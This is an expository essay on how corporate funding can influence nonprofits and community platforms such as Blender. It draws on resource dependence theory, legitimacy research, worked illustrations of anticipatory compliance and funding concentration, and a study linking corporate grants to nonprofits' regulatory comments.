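# Corporate Funding, Nonprofit Legitimacy and the Decisions of Community Platforms

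## What partnerships, community platforms and legitimacy are

A nonprofit–corporate partnership is a continuing exchange of money, goods, staff, data or reputation between a nonprofit organisation and a company. Charities have long had such partnerships with retailers, banks and manufacturers, and technology companies now also pay the organisations behind community platforms. A community platform is a website, software project, dataset or forum whose value comes largely from unpaid contributors or users. Its steward is the organisation that legally runs it, holds its money and signs its contracts.

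Company money may change a nonprofit's decisions. Even if it doesn't, the nonprofit may lose the trust of the people it relies on. When users of the free 3D-graphics program Blender objected to money from the AI company Anthropic, the organization that runs Blender changed Anthropic's paid membership to a single donation. Its chairman, Francesco Siddi, announced the change in *Upcoming Blender Development Fund and AI Policies* (2026). Partnerships between nonprofits and businesses are becoming more common and often bring accusations of "selling out", according to *Red Lines and Green Lights* (2026), a study in the journal *Business & Society*.

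### Forms of partnership

| Form | What the nonprofit receives | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|
| Donation | Money, sometimes for any purpose and sometimes for a named one | Goodwill, and in some countries a tax deduction |
| Sponsorship with a logo | Money and publicity | Public association with the nonprofit's name |
| Paid membership | Recurring money | Recognition, a contact person and often a hearing on future plans |
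| Data or search contract | Payment for a defined service | The service itself, such as fast bulk access to data or the default place in a browser's search box |
| In-kind gift | Products, services or staff time | Goodwill at low cost, and new users of its products |
| Seconded staff | Skilled labour | Early knowledge of the project and a hand in the work |

A plain donation requires the least from the recipient. In April 2026 Anthropic gave $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects that run data systems and websites. The foundation announced that the money would support its infrastructure, security and community (Apache Software Foundation, 2026). A single gift is not a continuing exchange, but a recipient that hopes for another has a continuing reason to keep the donor content. In-kind gifts can be just as simple. City Year, an American youth-service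 charity, began its relationship with the bootmaker Timberland by asking for fifty pairs of boots, according to The Communication Initiative.

A logo adds a public signal, which people can take as an endorsement even when nobody gave one. In *Explicit Donations and Inferred Endorsements*, Bower and Grau (2009) showed respondents print advertisements for a fictional children's learning company alongside fictional nonprofits. Some carried only the nonprofit's logo, some promised a donation with each purchase, and some included an explicit endorsement. Respondents inferred about as much endorsement from the logo alone as from the explicit endorsement. The experiment tested a nonprofit's logo on a company's advertisement, so it does not settle how people read a company's logo on a nonprofit's website.

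Membership usually also buys some access. At Blender, corporate membership starts at €6,000 a year, and the Blender Foundation offers these members the chance to monitor the projects they help fund more closely, join strategic discussions and comment on the roadmap. Members also get contacts on the board and in the development teams, and they take part in discussions of annual grant planning, according to CGPress' *Netflix Animation Studios joins Blender Development Fund as Corporate Patron*. The highest tier costs at least €240,000 a year, which Thacker (2026), in *Netflix Animation Studios donates €240k/year to Blender dev fund*, equated with the salaries of four full-time developers. Siddi has used these extras to distinguish membership from donation, reasoning that a displayed logo or a named contact can amount to a relationship, whereas a donation needs no agreement, as Thacker (2026)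 reported in *Anthropic's patronage of Blender downgraded to one-off donation*.

A contract differs from a gift in law because a company that has bought data or a search placement can insist on getting it, and the nonprofit can insist on payment. Seconded staff pose a difficulty because they work for the nonprofit while an outside employer pays them and decides their promotions.

### Why companies and nonprofits seek each other out

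Nonprofits look to business partly because their other income has become less reliable. Al-Tabbaa (2023), in *Nonprofit-Business Collaboration*, points to uncertain government funding and a decline in traditional philanthropy. Companies want their giving to achieve more, and they look for suitable partners. Partnerships may also increase their sales. Bower notes that in earlier studies, consumers rated a company's products more highly when it partnered with a nonprofit.

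Companies that fund community platforms often have a more direct motive. A studio that makes films with free software gains when the software improves, and paying a few developers at the steward costs far less than building a comparable program. Hobbyists who pay nothing and the studio's competitors also gain, which is a real public benefit of such funding.

Some evidence suggests that corporate donors also help nonprofits run more efficiently. *The Effect of Large Corporate Donors on Non-profit Performance* (Finley, Hall, Harris and colleagues, 2021) examined corporate gifts of $1 million or more. Recipients had higher revenue per employee, spent a larger share of their budgets on programmes and kept more of each donated dollar after fundraising costs. The gains were modest: an increase of one standard deviation in corporate gifts, relative to all private donations, was associated with 2.7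 per cent more revenue per employee, or about $10,300 at the average nonprofit. Large gifts from foundations and individuals showed little sign of a similar effect. The researchers credit the monitoring and expertise that companies supply, and they found that corporate gifts mattered when the company was more likely to have influence over the recipient. These measures do not show whether recipients stayed true to their purpose.

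### Austin's continuum

The management scholar James Austin used fifteen case studies to rank partnerships by how closely the two sides work together. At the philanthropic end, a company gives to a nonprofit, as with City Year's boots, and each side benefits modestly. In transactional collaboration, the two trade things of value. In cause-related marketing, for example, the company uses the nonprofit's name to sell a product and donates part of the price of each sale. In integrative collaboration, the closest kind, the partners align their missions and activities around a common social goal. Most of the partnerships Austin studied passed through these stages, though some skipped the philanthropic one.

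Closer collaboration between companies and nonprofits could create more value, but it may also do more harm. Heidi Herlin's doctoral thesis, as summarised on the website of the Finnish business school Hanken, found that the kind of cooperation people expect to solve social problems best can damage a nonprofit's identity.

Austin's continuum describes how much partners do together, but it is a poor guide to how much one depends on the other. A distant donor who supplies half of a nonprofit's budget may have more power over it than a close partner who supplies a fiftieth. This point is central to resource dependence theory, which explains organisations' behaviour by their need for outside resources.

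### Who holds power in a community platform

The steward holds formal power because it controls the servers and the bank account, employs the staff and signs the contracts. Contributors, the volunteers or users who write, code, moderate or vote, have a different kind of power because they can stop contributing. In open-source software they can also copy the code and carry on under another name, which programmers call a fork. People who only use the platform can leave, and a platform without an audience soon has little to offer contributors or funders. A funder can decline to make the next payment.

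Blender is an example of how these powers work together. The Blender Foundation runs the project's website and maintains the program under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the code. Contributors around the world supply code, documentation and testing, while donations pay for developers, designers and managers based in Amsterdam, according to the foundation's *More than Software*. An applicant for a developer grant needs the endorsement of an active core contributor. The foundation makes the final decision, subject to verification by the project's five top contributors.

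The Blender Foundation's *Funding Policy* gives donors no power to decide the project's direction. Contributors and the development and product leadership set the roadmap, and the foundation balances individual against corporate donations so that no donor, or category of donor, gains leverage. Corporate members can therefore express their views but not make the decisions, and how much influence those views have is less clear. Thacker concluded that large donors get no explicit influence over Blender's development, but judged the question of implicit influence "more debatable".

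A funder may take an interest in several kinds of decision:

- **Content rules:** whether a site accepts AI-generated text or images, and how it treats material about the funder.
- **Product plans:** which features the paid developers build, and in what order.
- **Data access:** who may copy the platform's content in bulk, at what price, and whether they may train AI models on it.
- **Rankings:** which products a leaderboard compares, and by what method.
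- **Public positions on law:** what the steward tells legislators and courts about copyright, privacy or the regulation of AI.

### Legitimacy

A steward can't use a salary to keep unpaid contributors, so it needs legitimacy, meaning that the people it relies on believe it acts properly and deserves support. Most researchers start from the sociologist Mark Suchman's definition in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995): a "generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the standards of some social system. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, left out "desirable" because it invited confusion with reputation and status. A person can dislike an organisation and still think it has a right to operate.

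Under either definition, legitimacy depends on what observers believe, so a steward can lose it despite behaving impeccably or keep it while behaving badly in secret.

Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. For example, a small animation studio supports Blender because it gets a capable program for free. Moral legitimacy rests on approval of what an organisation does, as when a volunteer writes documentation for Blender because they believe the foundation serves artists. Cognitive legitimacy exists where people understand an organisation so readily that they take it for granted. Someone who looks up a date on Wikipedia, for instance, does not normally ask whether a volunteer encyclopaedia should exist.

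Corporate money can strengthen a platform's legitimacy by one criterion and weaken it by another. Four more developers may please a studio but drive away a volunteer who objects to the company paying for them. Deephouse and colleagues add a regulatory criterion, conformity with law and official rules, and caution that the criteria overlap in practice.

Deephouse and colleagues also separate four conditions of legitimacy. An organisation is "accepted" if people take it for granted, "proper" if they have examined it and approved, "debated" if they actively disagree about it, and "illegitimate" if the prevailing view is that it should reform radically or close. Most organisations are passively accepted most of the time, because people don't have the energy to evaluate every organisation they deal with. The review describes a model by the psychologist Leigh Tost in which people keep using an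 old judgement until some event prompts them to reconsider. A controversial gift can be such an event. Deephouse and colleagues regard examined approval as more fragile than unquestioned acceptance, so even a steward that passes the resulting scrutiny ends up less secure than before.

Thaler and Sievert, in *Beyond Validity Cues*, found that individuals' beliefs about whether an organisation is proper range from strong acceptance through uncertainty and conditional support to rejection. For example, a contributor might accept corporate funding only if the funder gets no say over the roadmap. A yes-or-no survey question would miss that condition.

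Outside ties can also strengthen legitimacy. Deephouse and colleagues cite studies of Toronto nonprofits in which endorsements and relationships with other organisations were associated with better odds of survival. For a young or obscure nonprofit, having a well-known partner may serve as a recommendation.

### Mission drift and legitimate change

Mission drift is a lasting movement of an organisation's actions away from its stated purpose. A common example is a microfinance lender that sets out to serve the poor but comes to serve wealthier clients by making larger loans. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, instead define mission drift as a discontinuity that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. Their definition suits the study of reputation, but under it a false rumour would count as drift and a real departure that nobody had noticed would not.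 The term is more useful for describing conduct, since "legitimacy" already covers what outsiders believe.

Organisations also change purpose for good reasons. The American charity March of Dimes began as a campaign against polio and turned to birth defects once vaccines had brought the disease under control. Grimes and colleagues argue that departing from an established pattern can help an organisation adapt, provided it then works to make its image and actions match again. A change is legitimate when the people entitled to decide make it openly, through the organisation's own procedures and for reasons that would hold without the funder's money. An organisation is drifting if it keeps its old purpose on its website while spending its budget on other things.

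This makes drift hard to measure. Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson (2014), in *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions*, tracked changes in the services and clientele that nonprofits named in their mission statements. Their method misses drift that happens while the statement stays the same. A steward with several purposes is even harder to judge, because it can shift effort from one to another without abandoning any.

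### Three claims to keep apart

People who argue about corporate money often conflate three claims: that the money changed a decision, that the funder chose a recipient who already agreed, and that observers merely suspect influence. An example from Blender helps separate them. In its original announcement of Anthropic's membership, the Blender Foundation listed the Python API, an interface that lets people extend the program with their own code, among the features the money would support. Suppose the interface then improves.

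If the developers would not have done that work without the money, or not as soon, the money changed a decision. This is sponsor influence, and proving it requires evidence of what would otherwise have happened, such as dated plans from before the gift, internal correspondence, or a comparison with similar projects that received nothing. Blender's policy allows a large donation to accelerate existing plans. Such acceleration counts as influence because moving one feature up the queue can delay another. Sponsor influence also includes anticipatory compliance, in which a recipient avoids a decision because the funder might object, although the funder has asked for nothing. Since there is no request to document, investigators have to look for changes in behaviour when funding starts or stops.

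If the company gave because it liked work the developers had already planned, the result would look the same from outside. Evidence for this selection effect would include the project's position before its first contact with the funder, the funder's criteria and the candidates it turned down. Finley and colleagues faced the same problem, since companies may prefer well-run nonprofits. One of their remedies was propensity score matching, which compares recipients with non-recipients that had a similar estimated chance of getting a gift. Matching can only account for traits that researchers have measured, so a company that was good at spotting promising new directors would still appear to cause the improvement that followed. Selection can also do harm, because if companies fund only the groups that agree with them, those groups grow and the companies' critics do not, even though nobody has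 changed their mind.

Suspicion requires the least evidence to establish. Surveys, experiments and counts of departing donors can show that people believe the money bought influence and how that belief harms the platform, but they cannot show what the developers did. Even a mistaken belief harms the platform if volunteers leave over it. To show that the suspicion was unfounded, a steward would need evidence that its decisions stayed the same, not just a lack of proof that they changed.

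## How dependence on a funder can change decisions: the theory

A nonprofit's leaders may change a decision to please a funder who has asked for nothing, if they think that losing the money would harm the organisation and that they couldn't replace it. Resource dependence theory describes the conditions that put them in this position. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) argued that no organisation is autonomous, because each needs money, goods, staff or approval from others, and whoever controls those resources gains some control over what it does.

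### Resource dependence theory

Pfeffer and Salancik took their idea of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who wrote in 1962 that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person. Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, a set of university lecture notes, goes through the reasoning. Party A depends on party B to the extent that A wants something B controls. The dependence shrinks if A can easily get the same thing elsewhere. B's power over A then equals A's dependence on B:

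power of B over A = dependence of A on B

The same equation holds in the other direction, because B may need something from A. The party that depends less has the advantage, but if two parties need each other badly and equally, each can still extract concessions from the other.

Pfeffer and Salancik applied this to organisations and named three factors that determine how far one organisation depends on another: how important the resource is, how much discretion the provider has over it, and how few alternatives there are.

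A resource's importance depends on its magnitude, which is the share of an organisation's total inputs it makes up, and its criticality, which is how badly the organisation would function without it. One company might provide 40 per cent of a steward's budget for a new feature that the steward could cancel without much harm. Another might donate web hosting worth only 3 per cent of the budget, but this gift is more critical because the site would go offline without it.

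Discretion is the provider's freedom to decide who gets the resource and how they use it. In Jaquette's example, every organisation needs electricity, but a power company can't simply refuse to sell it. A company that has signed a three-year contract with a steward has less discretion than one that decides each year whether to repeat a gift. For the same sum, the contract creates less dependence, at least until renewal approaches.

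Alternatives are other providers of the same resource. A steward is not very dependent on a very large donor if several others are willing to replace it. Strong dependence requires all three conditions: an important resource, a provider free to withhold it, and no alternative provider.

Pfeffer and Salancik tested the theory on companies that sold to governments. They asked Israeli managers how much profit they would give up to invest in a development area that the government had created, and managers whose firms relied more on government sales said they would give up more. American defence contractors that depended more on the government replied more favourably to women seeking jobs, as affirmative action law encouraged. These are correlations, and the Israeli managers were answering a hypothetical question. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Nienhüser, 2008) describes a 1991 survey by Saidel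 of more than 80 nonprofits and 73 state organisations, which found that an organisation had more influence over its counterpart when it controlled a more important resource.

Nienhüser judged the theory well supported overall, but found that Pfeffer and Salancik had listed ways organisations respond to pressure without working out when they will comply and when they will resist. The theory can therefore help identify a steward that is exposed to pressure, but cannot predict whether it will give way. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, discussed a related worry, which they trace to Pfeffer himself, that the theory had become little more than an appealing metaphor. Almost any nonprofit can be said to depend on its funders' money, but this explains little unless someone also establishes what a funder could withhold and what the nonprofit could do about it.

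### How money reaches a decision

A company can make a direct demand. For example, it might tell a steward that it won't renew its membership unless the site drops a planned rule. Besides losing the rule, a steward that gives in attracts more demands, because, as Nienhüser explains, outsiders judge their chances of success by whether earlier demands worked. Organisations can also evade a demand without refusing it, by appearing to have already met it or by withholding the information the funder would need to check compliance. As a result, a funder can overestimate how much influence its money has bought.

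Anticipatory compliance occurs without any request from the funder. Baur and Schmitz (2012), in *Corporations and NGOs*, give the example of Save the Children, which sought support from companies such as Coca-Cola and Pepsi. The charity had tentatively backed campaigns for soda taxes in several American states, then stopped because it decided the subject was too controversial. Baur and Schmitz accept that the companies may have applied no direct pressure, and that the charity decided for itself that soda taxes were not a core concern.

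Emerson described how people who have to satisfy a more powerful party often adjust their own values so that giving in hurts less. This makes such cases even harder to judge, because a manager who drops a rule to protect a grant may come to think it was a bad rule anyway and say so sincerely.

A funder who wants agreement can also look for a recipient who already agrees. Baur and Schmitz recount that Shell, facing protests from the Ogoni people in Nigeria, preferred to negotiate with more pliable local leaders, who became known as the "Shell Chiefs". This selection becomes sponsor influence if other groups notice whom the company supports and soften their positions to qualify. Even when a grant comes before public comments that suit the donor, the timing alone doesn't show whether the donor influenced the recipient or chose one who already agreed.

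Restricted gifts steer work more openly. For *Understanding Government-Nonprofit Funding Agreements in Human Service Organizations Using Resource Dependence Theory*, Turpin and Shier (2026) interviewed 32 leaders of Canadian nonprofits about their government grants. Some had altered their programmes to fit funding criteria, and some applied to almost any funding scheme, whether or not it suited them. Funders also wanted elaborate evaluations but often didn't pay for them. When a senior official said that one organisation fitted none of the government's boxes, its leader told the official to find a new box, but such resistance was rare. The interviews concern governments, which tend to attach more conditions than companies do, but a company's gift for a named feature can steer work in the same way. If volunteers have to review the new code and the steward has to maintain it, the gift also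 directs time and money that the company didn't give.

Imitation changes decisions more slowly. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field become more alike because organisations that control resources press others to conform, uncertain organisations copy ones that seem successful, and professionals carry the same norms from job to job. Baur and Schmitz see this happening to nonprofits under pressure to produce quantifiable results. Funders could change a decision this way even if they had no view on it. For example, a steward might start to report monthly traffic because its corporate funders think in those terms, and later reject a strict content rule because traffic would fall.

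Money can also shift power inside the organisation that receives it. According to Pfeffer and Salancik, the departments best able to deal with an organisation's critical problems gain a larger say in its decisions, and powerful groups then favour leaders who will preserve their position. Jaquette says business school faculty at the University of Nebraska Omaha gained influence because they had the closest ties to local business leaders, the university's biggest providers of resources. At a steward that depends on corporate gifts, the staff who bring in the gifts may gain influence at the expense of those who look after the volunteers.

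### An illustration of anticipatory compliance

Some invented figures show how a steward might drop a rule that no funder has opposed. Suppose it has a budget of $10 million a year, of which one company provides 40 per cent, or $4 million. The managers are considering a new content rule and see a 25 per cent chance that the company will leave if they adopt it. They think they could replace half of the lost money. The expected loss from adopting the rule is:

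0.25 × 0.5 × $4 million = $0.5 million

If the managers value the rule at less than $0.5 million, they will drop it. The company has asked for nothing and may never learn that they were discussing the rule. This is still sponsor influence, because without the company's money the managers would have adopted any rule they thought worth having.

In the theory's terms, the $4 million reflects the importance of the resource, the 25 per cent chance that the company leaves depends on its discretion to do so, and the half of the money that the steward could replace reflects the steward's alternatives. A contract that obliged the company to keep paying would bring that chance close to zero while it lasted. If the steward could replace 90 per cent of the money, the expected loss would fall to $0.1 million and far fewer rules would be at risk.

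So far the calculation has left out the contributors. Suppose their unpaid work is worth $6 million a year, and that contributors who supply 10 per cent of it would leave if the steward dropped the rule. Dropping it would then cost $0.6 million in lost work, against an expected $0.5 million for adopting it. The managers should now adopt the rule even if they see no other value in it. In general, they should adopt it when:

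V + cW > p(1 − r)F

Here V is the value of the rule itself, W is the value of contributors' work and c is the share of that work lost if the rule is dropped. On the other side, F is the funder's annual payment, p is the chance that the funder leaves because of the rule and r is the share of the payment that the steward could replace.

The margin in this example is thin. If the managers put the chance of the company leaving above 30 per cent, they will again drop a rule that has no other value to them. Secrecy also weakens contributors' influence, because they can't leave over a decision they don't know about. If the managers see only an even chance of contributors finding out, the expected cost of dropping the rule falls to $0.3 million, and they will again drop any rule worth less than $0.2 million to them. Contributors therefore have more power where the steward discusses proposals in public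 before deciding.

The sum also counts a dollar's worth of volunteer work as equal to a dollar in the bank. A steward that has to pay its staff next month may value the cash more, and a cautious one will give extra weight to the small chance of losing its biggest funder.

### Concentrated income and shared interests

The obvious way to reduce dependence on a funder is to have more funders. Tremblay Boire (2014) distinguishes two dimensions of diversification, the number of funding sources and the distribution of income among them. A common measure captures both by summing the squares of each source's share of revenue. It equals 1 when all the money comes from one source and approaches 0 when it comes from many small ones.

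Take two imaginary platforms that each get 60 per cent of their income from companies and the rest from forty small donors.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate funders | One at 60% | Five at 12% each |
| Other donors | Forty at 1% each | Forty at 1% each |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.364 | 0.076 |
| Income at risk if one company objects to a decision | 60% | 12% |
| Income at risk if every company objects | 60% | 60% |

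For Platform A the sum is 0.60² + 40 × 0.01², or 0.364. For Platform B it is 5 × 0.12² + 40 × 0.01², or 0.076. By this measure Platform B's funding is much less concentrated, and the platform is safer in a dispute with a single company.

Now suppose both platforms plan to charge companies for bulk access to their data, and every corporate funder opposes the plan. Each platform has a budget of $10 million, and each funder has a 25 per cent chance of leaving. Before any lost funding is replaced, Platform A's expected loss is 0.25 × $6 million, or $1.5 million. Platform B's is 5 × 0.25 × $1.2 million, also $1.5 million.

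Platform B's five funders have the same reason to leave, and one departure makes the next easier. If they decided independently, the chance of all five leaving would be only about one in a thousand, so the platform would still have some protection. But if all five act together, Platform B is in the same position as Platform A. Its manager may also struggle to replace a departing company, because the most likely replacements are in the same industry and have the same objection.

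Counting the five companies as one funder makes more sense on a question like this, and it raises Platform B's figure to 0.364 as well. A cap on each donor's share has the same weakness unless it also covers groups of donors with a common interest. The grouping has to change with the question, because five AI companies may all want cheap data but disagree about how a leaderboard should rank their products.

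### Co-optation

The routes described so far concern particular decisions. Co-optation is a broader change, in which a critic enters a relationship that weakens its criticism. Baur and Schmitz trace the concept to the sociologist Philip Selznick in 1948, and define it in this setting as bringing a challenging group's interests into line with a corporation's goals. They are most concerned about watchdogs, which are valuable to the public because they are willing to criticise companies.

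Baur and Schmitz identify sponsorship, product endorsements and personal ties as ways this can happen. In one of their cases, the Canadian grocery chain Loblaws invited the environmental group Pollution Probe to endorse a line of green products for a 1 per cent royalty. Pollution Probe had been a technically competent watchdog, but it stopped challenging business interests in public. Its agreement with Loblaws gave it no right to test the products or publish results, so when Greenpeace attacked the endorsement, Pollution Probe had little evidence that it was still independent. It later adopted criteria for future endorsements. Personal ties can raise similar doubts without any payment. When Swiss Interchurch Aid appointed Nestlé's general director to its board, it gained financial expertise and business contacts, but activists asked how it could still campaign for affordable drinking water.

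Baur and Schmitz argue that demands for accountability make the problem worse. Charity raters who reward low overheads and measurable results encourage nonprofits to attend to donors, who read the ratings, at the expense of the people they serve. Advocacy and critical research do badly by these standards because their results are slow and hard to count. Baur and Schmitz also cite Michael Edwards's finding that 22 of 25 American joint ventures between nonprofits and businesses had significant conflicts between the mission and the demands of corporate stakeholders. The two most financially successful ventures had moved furthest from their social mission. However, a conflict does not necessarily mean that the nonprofit gave in, and joint ventures involve much closer ties than most donations.

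Few community platforms exist to criticise companies, but many do some of a watchdog's work, for example by hosting a forum where users report faults in a sponsor's product. Co-optation there might mean that the steward moves complaints into a private channel with the sponsor, which could get faults fixed sooner but hide them from everyone else.

### How mission drift starts

Tremblay Boire points out that Pfeffer and Salancik rejected the idea that a mission defines an organisation. They thought organisations would alter their goals and take up unrelated activities whenever survival required it, so on their view mission drift is normal and even expected. This usefully corrects the view that drift always involves a betrayal, but it does not explain why some nonprofits keep to their purpose for decades while equally dependent ones do not.

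Other researchers have looked for causes of mission drift beyond the funder. Jones (2007), in *The Multiple Sources of Mission Drift*, examined the economist Burton Weisbrod's advice that nonprofits should avoid unrelated business activities, and concluded that commercial ventures were only one source of drift and not the most threatening. Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, emphasised the role of governing boards. Organisations that pursue a social mission by commercial means have to answer for both social and financial performance, and to several groups with different interests. A steward that sells data to companies so that readers can use a site for free has the same difficulty. It will see a lost customer in its accounts within a month, but may take years to notice a decline in what it offers readers. A board that reviews only the accounts will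 therefore tend to favour customers over readers.

Grimes and colleagues trace mission drift to conflicting values inside and around an organisation, which divide its leaders' attention. Whether the conflict affects the organisation's core depends partly on how freely its leaders can allocate resources. Leaders with very little freedom follow whoever pays. Leaders with a large surplus become less disciplined and fund pet projects, as when AOL used its soaring share price to buy Time Warner. Leaders between these extremes have enough freedom to refuse a funder but not enough to fund pet projects, so they make only peripheral changes. This is a theoretical proposition that Grimes and colleagues did not test. If it is right, a large unrestricted gift could cause drift even if the donor wanted no influence.

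Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh? Then Time to Head Upstream*, did not dispute that part of the argument but objected that Grimes and colleagues treat a mission as a single purpose. Most organisations have several. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues argue that conflicting values can prevent drift, because groups that care about different goals stop any one set of interests from taking over. This fits community platforms well, since developers, readers and corporate users each defend something different. The danger is that a steward starts to listen mainly to those who pay.

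Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also note that earlier research had treated drift as slow, unintended and often visible only in retrospect. Anticipatory compliance could produce that pattern. If the steward in the illustration had no contributors to worry about and dropped ten rules worth $0.3 million each, it would give up $3 million of value through decisions that each looked prudent.

### Why a dependent nonprofit may still decide freely

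Many funders have no wish to interfere. A studio that pays for free software may only want the software to keep working, and a company that gives for the sake of its reputation would damage that reputation if it were caught giving orders. Some companies value a partner's independence for its own sake. Baur and Schmitz quote an adviser at Shell who called independence Amnesty International's "most precious resource" and said that Shell must never compromise it.

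This is a good reason to doubt that every corporate gift comes with hidden demands. It is less reassuring about anticipatory compliance, which depends on what the steward believes about the funder. The 25 per cent in the illustration was the managers' estimate, so they would have dropped the rule even if the company had never considered leaving. A funder that means no harm can help by committing in advance to keep paying regardless of what the steward decides. If a written promise to do so lowered the managers' estimate to 5 per cent, the expected loss would fall from $0.5 million to $0.1 million.

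Recipients also have bargaining power. In Emerson's theory, a weaker party can improve its position by wanting the resource less, finding it elsewhere, making itself more necessary to the stronger party, or cutting off the stronger party's alternatives. The lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing* add tactics for organisations with several providers, such as telling one that its request conflicts with another's, or promising to deal with it later. Scott and Davis cite Pfeffer and Salancik's view that large organisations can better resist immediate pressure and have more time to respond to threats. In a study Nienhüser describes, nonprofits with strong ties to the local elite and services in high demand had more power over the umbrella organisation that financed them.

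Taylor, Aveling and colleagues (2023), in *Building resilient partnerships*, go further and argue that resource dependence accounts exaggerate how dependent the nonprofit is and overlook how much the business has to change. They studied four partnerships in Boston that had lasted six to ten years, using 113 interviews. However, all four had survived, and the researchers had excluded relationships that consisted only of payments, so the study is a poor guide to nonprofits whose sponsor only gives money. Lefroy and Tsarenko (2013), in *From receiving to achieving*, surveyed 273 people with experience of their nonprofit's corporate partnership. They found that a partner's reputation helped the nonprofit achieve its objectives more through the quality of the relationship than through dependence. The nonprofits reported their own success, though, and one that is satisfied with a partnership may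 also be complying with its partner's wishes.

The bargaining power of a community platform's steward depends on whether it can withhold what the company wants. An AI company may badly need the platform's text for training and have no good substitute. But if an open licence lets anyone copy that text, the steward has little discretion over it and so gains little power from it. The steward can still bargain with what it controls, such as fast bulk access, technical support and its staff's attention. Contributors may have more leverage than the steward, because only they can decide whether to keep producing content.

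Corporate money can also make a nonprofit less dependent on its other funders. The Canadian leaders whom Turpin and Shier interviewed complained that governments changed their priorities without warning, and one said that a change of government or philosophy could leave an organisation cut off. Suppose a nonprofit gets its entire $1 million income from one ministry, and a company then gives it another $1 million. The sum of squared income shares falls from 1 to 0.5, and if the nonprofit offended either funder and lost its support, it could survive on the remaining $1 million. The benefit is greatest when the two funders want different things. If both dislike a proposed rule, the nonprofit is no freer to adopt it than before.

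Independence from individual donors is less clearly a benefit. It may let a steward keep a sound rule through a wave of public anger, but it also removes a check on the steward, since small donors are often users who notice when a platform gets worse. Ma, Jing and Han (2018), in *Predicting Mission Alignment and Preventing Mission Drift*, offer some evidence that this check matters. They measured how closely the wording of foundations' programme descriptions matched their mission statements, and found a closer match where more income came from personal donations and service revenue. The match was weaker where more came from membership dues and donations from organisations. The service revenue result suggests that earning money need not pull a nonprofit away from its mission, which is consistent with Jones's conclusion about commercial ventures. Similar wording is only a rough sign of similar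 conduct, though, since a foundation can describe its programmes in the language of its mission while running them to suit a donor.

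## Statistical studies of corporate grants and what recipients say

To find out whether corporate money changes what nonprofits do, researchers need dated records of both gifts and decisions for many organisations over many years. US regulations make both available. Federal agencies must publish most new rules in draft, then invite and consider public comments before finalising them, and most agencies keep the comments on a government website. Corporate foundations, the charities through which many large companies give, must list every grant above $5,000 on public tax returns.

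Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) joined these records in *Hall of Mirrors*. Their data covered companies that appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500, two lists of large American businesses, between 1995 and 2016, and comments filed between 2003 and 2016. The sample contains 892 companies that commented at least once, and about 11,000 nonprofits that both commented and received a grant from at least one of the companies' foundations. For about 10 per cent of the average company's comments, a nonprofit the company had recently funded commented on the same rule.

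### Comparing each pair with itself

Drug companies tend to fund health charities, and both tend to comment on health rules. Both would comment even if the money changed nothing, so a simple comparison of funded and unfunded nonprofits would mistake a selection effect for sponsor influence. Bertrand and colleagues addressed this with fixed effects, a method that gives each company-nonprofit pair its own baseline and measures departures from it.

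Suppose a drug company and a patients' charity comment on the same rule in one of the six years without a recent grant, and in two of the four years with one. The chance rises from 17 to 50 per cent, which counts as evidence. A pair that comments on the same rules every year, with or without a grant, adds nothing to the estimate, however close the two are.

Across all possible pairs of a company and a nonprofit, the average chance that both comment on the same rule in a given year is 0.175 per cent. The table shows how much that chance rises when the company has given the nonprofit a grant in the same year or the year before.

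| What the comparison holds constant | Rise in percentage points | Rise relative to the 0.175% average |
|---|---|---|
| The year | 1.167 | 667% |
| The year, the company and the nonprofit | 0.727 | 415% |
| The year and the company–nonprofit pair | 0.133 | 76% |
| The pair, and how active each side was in each year | 0.080 | 46% |

In the researchers' preferred comparison, which holds the year and the company-nonprofit pair constant, a company and a nonprofit were 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule after a grant. Without accounting for each pair's baseline, the increase would look almost nine times as large. Most of the overlap in commenting between companies and the nonprofits they fund therefore reflects which nonprofits the companies choose to fund.

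The 76 per cent figure can also mislead, because its base is the average for all possible pairs, most of which never exchange money. The table implies that pairs with a recent grant comment on the same rule about 1.3 per cent of the time. For those pairs, a rise of 0.133 percentage points is an increase of about a tenth over what they would have done without the grant. The effect is statistically significant, but it does not mean that a typical grant recipient nearly doubles its support for a donor.

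### Timing and wording

In their strictest comparison, Bertrand and colleagues found that grants made the year before the comments predicted shared commenting, but grants made the year after did not. If the company and the nonprofit merely had lasting interests in common, the later grants should have predicted it too. Grants made in the same year predicted it only weakly. The records give only years, so some of those grants must have arrived after the comment.

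The timing also counts against the idea that companies reward nonprofits after they comment, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that both develop the same interest at the same time. If a draft rule threatens both a bank and a housing charity, the bank may look for allies and give to the charity a few months before both comment on the rule.

To compare what the comments said, the researchers used latent semantic analysis, which turns each document into a list of numbers summarising its words. Words that few other documents use count for more. The similarity of two comments is the cosine of the angle between their lists, *a* and *b*:

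similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for the length of each list. Two comments with the same mix of words score 1, and two with nothing in common score about 0.

After a recent grant, a pair's comments were closer than usual by 6.1 per cent of a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely scores vary. This is a small shift, which would move a typical pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd if the scores followed a bell curve. The evidence is also weaker than for shared commenting, because the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. If grants made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large up to one time in ten. A looser comparison, with separate baselines for companies and nonprofits but not for pairs, gives a smaller but statistically stronger result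 of 4.7 per cent of a standard deviation.

Two organisations can use the same words to argue opposite sides, so Bertrand and colleagues also counted negative words to estimate how hostile each comment was to the rule. Grants had no consistent effect on how closely the tone of the two comments matched. The researchers conclude that recipients were not using language similar to their donors' to argue against them, but the result is also no evidence that recipients' attitudes moved towards their donors'.

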